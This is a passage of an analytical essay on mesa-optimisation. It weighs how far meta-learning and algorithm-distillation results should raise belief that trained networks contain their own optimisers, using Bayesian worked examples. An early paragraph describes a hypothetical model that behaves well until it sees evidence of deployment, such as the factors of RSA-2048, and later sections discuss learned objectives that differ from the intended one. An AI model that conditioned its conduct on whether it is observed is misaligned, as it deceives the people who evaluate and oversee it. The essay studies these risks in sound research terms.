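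Further training can also make a role more permanent. Shanahan and colleagues' argument concerns base models, which have learned only to predict text. Companies fine-tune these models to play a friendly, helpful assistant in nearly every conversation, so part of the character comes from the weights instead of the prompt. Douglas and colleagues' diamond-and-heart game is a simple example, in which further training turns a model that imitates random players into one that always opens with a diamond. Janus's point about training no longer applies to fine-tuned models either, because their own actions now affect how their weights change.

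*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* describes two ways the reply could fail altogether. The network might be an optimiser that predicts text only because this serves some other objective, which changing the role would not affect. Or a simulated character might care about the world outside the simulation, much as people who suspect they live in a simulation might care about whatever lies beyond it. Such a character could behave well until it found evidence that its output was being used in the real world. The post's example of such evidence is the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody is known to have factored. Seeing them would suggest that the model's training was over. Both possibilities are speculative. The second also requires a character with an unusual preoccupation, and according to the post, people who think about the simulation hypothesis rarely let it affect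 what they do.

### Three properties that can come apart

Much of the disagreement comes from using "optimiser" for at least three properties: adapting to feedback, searching over options, and having an objective that persists across contexts. A thermostat responds to temperature and has a fixed target, but it doesn't search. A chess program with fixed evaluation rules searches and always has the objective of winning, but it doesn't learn from its losses. A simulated Thompson sampler adapts, but it may not search and may lose its objective as soon as the prompt changes. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search would usually come with a coherent objective, but said in a footnote that it was unclear whether search was either necessary or sufficient.

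**Adapting to feedback** is the easiest to show, because we can test it without looking inside the network. We change one result in the record and keep everything else the same. If the sixth pull, on A, wins instead of losing, the probability of choosing A next should be 13/14 instead of 23/28. A rising learning curve is weaker evidence, because a model that has learned that agents usually improve over time could produce one whatever rewards it received.

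**Searching over options** requires evidence from inside the network. In the example with two pulls left, a planner has to work out what would happen after a loss on A, although no such loss has occurred. Suppose researchers find where the network stores A's expected payout after that imagined loss, and change it from 0.5 to 0. B would then be the better second pull in that branch, with a rate of 0.25, so the total for starting with A should fall from 1.2 to

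0.6 + 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 1.1.

If the network's total changed in this way, that would be good evidence that the network was comparing possible futures, because a network that only recalled a value for each arm would have no such branch to change. Behaviour is a poor guide here, as Fang and Rajan's navigators showed by taking shortcuts that looked planned.

**An objective that persists across contexts** is easiest to detect when the context gives no reason to pursue it. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, and is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. If it heads skilfully for the red objects, it has carried an objective into the new setting, though not the one its trainers intended. If it wanders aimlessly, it may not have carried over any objective.

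For a model that simulates many agents, the test has to vary the agent's aim as well as the surroundings. Suppose the record clearly shows that a gambler is trying to lose, and such gamblers pull the worse arm 90% of the time. A good predictor should assign that arm a probability of 90%. If the model assigns it only 70%, it may just be a poor predictor. But suppose the model assigns too much probability to the winning arm for every kind of gambler, including those who choose at random, even when a long record makes the gambler's aim obvious. The model would then be giving up accuracy in order to win, which is hard to explain if only the gamblers have goals. Habit could still explain this, because most gamblers in the training data presumably wanted to win, so the researchers would also need to try games in which winning looked quite different.

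Andreas suggests a way to look for the same thing inside a network. A belief should depend strongly on what the agent has observed, while a desire should affect its actions without depending on those observations. In the bandit model, the estimate for A changes with every result, but a preference for wins over losses should stay the same throughout the game. If researchers could find that preference in the activations, they could replace the gambler who wants to win with one who wants to lose and check whether the preference changed sign.

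## How far should simulated learning change beliefs about internal optimisation?

In 2020, two years before DeepMind's paper on algorithm distillation, AI safety researchers had a similar argument about networks that other researchers had trained directly to earn reward. The networks kept learning new tasks after their weights were fixed. Some readers concluded that training tends to create optimisers spontaneously. Others replied that elementary theory predicts this behaviour, so seeing it shouldn't change the mind of anyone who knows the theory. In both disputes, how much the observation should change beliefs depends on how probable it was under each rival hypothesis, and people often had different hypotheses in mind.

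### Networks that keep learning

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained recurrent networks on families of related tasks. At each step, a network received its last action and the resulting reward. An ordinary actor-critic algorithm adjusted the weights to increase reward. The researchers cleared the network's memory at the start of every episode, so it had to work out each task afresh. They then froze the weights and gave the network new tasks.

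One family consisted of two-armed machines, with payout rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. After 20,000 training episodes of 100 pulls each, the best networks did better on new machines than Thompson sampling or UCB, but worse than the Gittins index, which calculates how much each arm is worth, including the value of learning more about it. When the researchers withheld the rewards from the network's input, it played no better than chance.

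*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) independently introduced a very similar method, which DeepMind later compared with algorithm distillation. On bandit problems with ten arms and 100 pulls, its network won 83.5 times on average, compared with 82.8 for an approximate Gittins index and 49.9 for random choice.

With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network won 439 times, compared with 464 for the Gittins index. To find out whether the shortfall came from the network or its training, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index's choices, which was algorithm distillation on a small scale, six years before DeepMind's paper. This network matched the Gittins index on new machines.

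In 2018 Wang and others proposed that the brain works similarly, with the dopamine system slowly training the prefrontal cortex, which then runs a faster learning procedure in its own activity. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes their model as an agent that can learn rapidly with fixed parameters, provided the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks.

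### The dispute of 2020

A post on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, brought this research to a wider audience and became one of the most upvoted in the forum's history. It drew on an interview with Matthew Botvinick, one of the DeepMind researchers, who recalled that a second learning algorithm had appeared without anyone designing it. This seemed to require only a system with memory, training by reinforcement learning, and a series of similar tasks. The post's author called it a relatively clear example of mesa-optimisation, and tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce mesa-optimisation.

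A critic replied that the result followed from basic reinforcement learning theory. A gambler who doesn't know which arm is better has to keep track of past results to play well, so the best policy for a series of unfamiliar machines must depend on the history. Reinforcement learning often finds policies close to the best. The critic concluded that we should expect a trained network to explore and then settle on the better arm, so seeing it do so is no reason to change one's mind. The critic agreed that the policy could be called a learning algorithm and objected only to treating the result as surprising.

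The critic also asked what people meant by the likelihood of mesa-optimisation. If they meant the chance that a network's weights encode a search algorithm, the critic thought these experiments provided almost no evidence, because they showed only that the networks behaved well. If they meant the chance that a trained network will learn without further changes to its weights, the critic could not see how an intelligent system could fail to do so.

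Like the Bayesian account of prediction, the critic's argument assumes an expressive enough network and fully successful training, as *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) notes for learning from reward. Both describe what a successful network will do, but not how often training will produce one. Wang and colleagues had mixed success on a task adapted from an experiment with monkeys. Two unfamiliar pictures appear together repeatedly, and choosing the same one is always rewarded, so a single try reveals which to choose. Training reached the highest level of performance in 43% of runs with the better of two network designs and in 26% with the other.

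The post's author objected that the DeepMind researchers were experienced in machine learning and had still been surprised. The critic accepted this as evidence against the claim that the result was obvious. But the 2016 paper makes the result seem less accidental. Wang and colleagues cite research on fixed-weight learning going back to 1990, and they extend a 2001 method from predicting correct answers to earning reward. They also say they expected their networks to learn the picture task from a single example. The researchers did not program the learning rule, but they chose tasks that required one and supplied the rewards it would need.

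### Better than repeating the winner

Another commenter pointed out that the networks might be following a very simple rule, such as usually picking whichever arm had done best in the last ten steps. A defender replied that this would be a poor strategy, and that researchers had found such networks tracking the statistics a Bayesian learner would need, such as the number of wins and losses on each arm.

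One experiment by Wang and colleagues rules out the simple rule of favouring whatever has paid best. In each game of five pulls, one of ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. An eleventh arm paid at most 1, but its payout identified the good arm (0.2 meant arm 2, for example). Pulling the eleventh arm first and then the good arm four times earns 20.55 on average, 0.55 from the first pull and 20 from the rest. Trying the other arms one by one until the good one turns up earns only 11 on average. The simple rule gives no reason to seek out the eleventh arm, which never pays more than the others. The trained network pulled it first and then pulled the good arm, which it had not yet tried in that game.

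This doesn't show that the network compared possible futures while it played. It could have followed a fixed rule of pulling the eleventh arm first and then the arm that its payout indicates. The defender quoted a description of such training as compiling a learning strategy that an agent can later load. That description supports the claim that the network learns, but also suggests that any search for a good strategy could have happened during training.

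The post's author thought another experiment pointed to planning. The agent chooses between two actions. Action 1 leads to state X 75% of the time and otherwise to state Y, while action 2 does the reverse. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Suppose the agent takes action 1, lands in Y and is rewarded. A learner that only credits the action with the reward will repeat action 1, whereas a planner will infer that Y is probably the better state and switch to action 2, which leads there more often.

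The trained network switched, but it could have done so without look-ahead by learning four fixed responses: action 2 after a win in Y or a loss in X, and action 1 after a win in X or a loss in Y. Wang and colleagues point out that a system without planning can produce the same pattern if it represents its situation suitably, and they suspect their network did so.

The post's author also made an argument that did not depend on these small networks. If the dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex in this way, and the prefrontal cortex searches through plans, then the only generally intelligent system we know of contains an inner optimiser. More capable AI systems might develop one too. That would be relevant evidence, but both premises need support from neuroscience. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* cites later experiments that support the theory of how the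 brain learns. Those experiments would strengthen the first premise without showing that the resulting learner searches.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* described research of this kind as the closest that machine learning had come to producing mesa-optimisers. One of its co-authors later agreed that these results were not evidence about internal structure. The two positions are compatible, because the closest known candidate may still not be a mesa-optimiser.

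### Rival readings of the 2022 result

In the algorithm distillation paper, the model seemed to carry out a narrow learning procedure on the ten-armed machine, which is enough to count as mesa-optimisation under the loosest definition. Nobody has shown that it searches. Many readers nonetheless took the paper as strong evidence of a mesa-optimiser in an existing system. One commenter on LessWrong called the model a proof of concept, and evidence that current architectures could easily end up with the wrong aims. But a learning procedure could serve good aims, bad aims or none. Another commenter said that inner misalignment usually means giving up reward in early episodes to gain more in later ones, and saw no evidence of this in the paper.

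A more cautious reading was that generative models can contain agents. A commenter defending it said that models trained to imitate agents can learn to behave like agents, but that this was no evidence that models trained as useful tools would suddenly develop an agent inside. The distinction is easy to apply to DeepMind's models, which Laskin and colleagues trained only on the records of learning agents. It is harder to apply to language models, because their training text is full of people pursuing goals. A language model sold as a tool has therefore also learned to imitate agents, and if it acts like one, imitation may be the whole explanation.

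The commenter who expected generative models to be passable simulators of agents, including agents that optimise, saw almost no evidence either way in the results. Another commenter said they would have strongly expected these results from a description of the experiments. They added that the tasks seemed specially chosen to be solvable with a short context, so the results showed little about how far the method could go.

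### Working out the size of the update

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare these readings. If H is a hypothesis and E an observation, then

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose H is the hypothesis that training tends to give networks general-purpose optimisers even when their training tasks don't require them. Suppose also that someone gives H a probability of 20%. All the probabilities here are illustrative.

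First, suppose a model trained on learning histories improves by trial and error on new tasks of the same family. If H is true, this has a probability of perhaps 95%. If H is false, it is still very likely, say 90%, because training penalised the model for failing to predict how learners improve. The new probability of H is

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.19 / 0.91, or about 21%.

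Now suppose instead that a model trained only on Dark Room passes the test proposed on LessWrong and learns in context to find a key and then a door, which nothing in its training called for. If the observation has a probability of 60% when H is true and 20% when H is false, the new probability of H is

(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.28, or about 43%.

The observation that was less likely under both hypotheses changes the belief much more, because its likelihood ratio is 3 instead of about 1.06. About twenty independent observations of the weaker kind would have the same effect. Real results are rarely independent, since a single theory predicts most of them, so a second bandit experiment with a similar result to the first adds very little evidence.

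The reward-trained networks of 2016, DeepMind's distilled models and the language models fine-tuned on UCB's choices are all the weaker sort of evidence, because their training rewarded them for learning or for copying something that learned. Kirsch and colleagues' image classifier is closer to the stronger sort. It learned to classify clothing after training on scrambled digits, although training on scrambled digits rewarded a method that also works on clothing.

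Pretrained language models are harder to judge. Lee and colleagues observe that large transformers can perform well from a few examples on tasks "they were not explicitly trained to solve". This is more surprising than when a model trained on learning histories learns, but training can reward an ability that nobody intended to train. Text is full of lists, translations and worked exercises, and a model predicts them better if it can pick up a pattern from the first few items.

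Most of the disagreement about DeepMind's result is about the 90% chance that the model would learn even without the general tendency towards optimisers that H describes. Someone who put that chance at 50% would raise their probability for H from 20% to 32%. There are two separate reasons to prefer 90%. Without that tendency, a model may still succeed by a shortcut, such as returning to the last reward, or it may copy a genuine but narrow learning algorithm because its training data contained one.

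A failure would have been more informative than the success. On the same figures, a failure had a probability of 5% if H was true and 10% if H was false, so it would have reduced the probability of H from 20% to 11%. In practice, researchers would first suspect a badly chosen context length or too little training, so the update would be smaller.

### Three hypotheses with different evidence

People who ask whether a result is evidence of internal optimisation may have any of three claims in mind. The capacity claim is that a network can carry out a learning or optimising procedure with fixed weights. The training claim is that ordinary training produces such a procedure without being designed to. The objective claim is that the resulting optimiser has a lasting objective of its own, which may differ from the one its developers intended.

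| Observation | Capacity claim | Training claim | Objective claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed weights carry out a learning algorithm | Settles it for that algorithm | None | None |
| A model trained on learning histories, or on many related tasks, learns similar new ones | Strong | Weak | Almost none |
| A pretrained language model depends on signals like temporal-difference errors | Strong | Moderate | Almost none |
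| A model learns a new kind of task that nothing in its training called for | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| A model keeps favouring one outcome when its role and surroundings change | Weak | Weak | Strong |

The ratings are rough judgements of how strongly each observation would support each claim. The last two rows describe results that would matter if researchers obtained them. The table also shows why people who agree on the facts of an experiment can still disagree about what it shows. For example, DeepMind's paper gives someone who doubted that a transformer could learn by trial and error in context good evidence that it can, but it hardly bears on whether a chatbot has plans of its own.

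The 2016 experiments were not designed to test the claim about objectives. The networks were both trained and scored on reward, so the tests could not have revealed a separate objective that led to the same choices. The researchers also cleared each network's memory between tasks, so only an objective built into the weights could have lasted from one task to the next. The tasks were unlikely to reveal such an objective.

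Evidence for the capacity claim raises the probability of the objective claim, because a network can't contain an optimiser with its own objective unless it can contain an optimiser. The size of the increase depends on how much doubt there was about capacity. Suppose someone gives the capacity claim a probability of 90%, the training claim 40% if the capacity claim is true, and the objective claim 25% if both of the others are true. The objective claim then has a probability of 9%, and an experiment that proves only the capacity claim raises it to 10%. For someone who began with 30% for capacity and agreed on the rest, the same experiment would raise it from 3% to 10%.

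### When the result should not have been a surprise

Suppose a reader had not foreseen DeepMind's result. In 2022 this reader gave the result a probability of 60% if H was true and 20% if H was false, and so raised their probability for H from 20% to 43%. The reader then learns why training on learning histories would produce the same behaviour whether or not H is true. They should now return to 20% and repeat the calculation with the better figures, which gives 21%, because the 43% depended on estimates they no longer accept.

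One commenter in the 2020 discussion first called the result a big deal and evidence that mesa-optimisation was likely and hard to avoid. After reading the critic's reply, they became less sure, and wondered whether the result was evidence only for people who had not understood the theory well enough to predict it. They thought they might be one of those people, but also that they would have predicted the result if asked.

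That last thought is hard to check, since most results look more predictable once we know them. Earlier work is a better test than memory. Duan and colleagues had already trained a network to imitate the Gittins index, so by 2022 there was good reason to expect that a network could copy a bandit algorithm. Their result gave less reason to expect success in the image-based Watermaze.

A reader who was surprised may still need to change their beliefs a lot. Suppose they had thought there was a 30% chance that a network with memory, trained for reward on many related tasks, would keep learning after its weights were frozen. The critic considered such learning close to certain in an intelligent system. The argument for not updating assumes a starting probability much higher than 30%, so it doesn't apply to this reader. They should move most of the way to the critic's view, partly because of the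 theory and partly because the experiments show that real networks can meet the theory's conditions.

Jiang and colleagues combined all three conditions from the 2020 post when they trained a language model across repeated attempts at puzzles. Anyone who accepts the theory should expect such training to produce models that adapt after deployment, even before each new system has been shown to do so.

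### Where the case for no update fails

The argument for changing one's mind very little relies on the premise that an observation one already expected is weak evidence. There is a mathematical basis for this. Since the probability that H and E are both true can't exceed the probability of H alone,

P(H | E) ≤ P(H) / P(E).

If someone gives H a probability of 20% and the observation a probability of 91%, making the observation can raise their probability for H to at most 22%, whatever the two likelihoods are, so the premise is correct for them.

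Dismissing a result because it was expected can mislead someone who already believes the hypothesis. Suppose they give hypothesis H a probability of 90%, and the observation has a probability of 99% if H is true and 20% if H is false. They then expect the observation with a probability of about 91%. But its likelihood ratio is about 5, so seeing it reduces their doubt about H from 10% to about 2%. The observation was predictable mainly because they already believed H, and it is still strong evidence against the alternative. Before dismissing a result as expected, one has to ask whether it would also have been expected if the hypothesis were false.

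The 2022 comment passes this test if its author expected the result only because generative models are good at simulation, since that expectation need not depend on whether training tends to produce general-purpose optimisers. It fails if the author expected good simulation because they already thought networks contained many such optimisers.

The argument also predicts only a rough copy of a learning algorithm. It doesn't predict that the copy would learn from less experience than the original, as DeepMind's did, though the way the researchers recorded the learning histories can explain that result. If a copy learned from less experience than its source even when every record was complete, or if a copy learned a different kind of task, the argument would give no reason to ignore it.

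The argument can hold merely because of how its terms are defined. In the 2020 discussion, the post's author joked about being a "search panpsychist", someone who sees search almost everywhere. The critic replied that, on such a view, any generally intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning is a mesa-optimiser by definition. The probability that such a system is a mesa-optimiser would then be close to 100% before any experiment, so no experiment could raise it much.

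If optimisation requires internal search, a predictable learning curve does not settle whether the model optimises. Examining the model's internals could still provide strong evidence. Suppose researchers found a general planning procedure inside a Dark Room model, whose training tasks don't need one. If the probability of this finding were 50% when H was true and 5% when H was false, it would raise the probability of H from 20% to 71%, even though the model's rewards were as expected.
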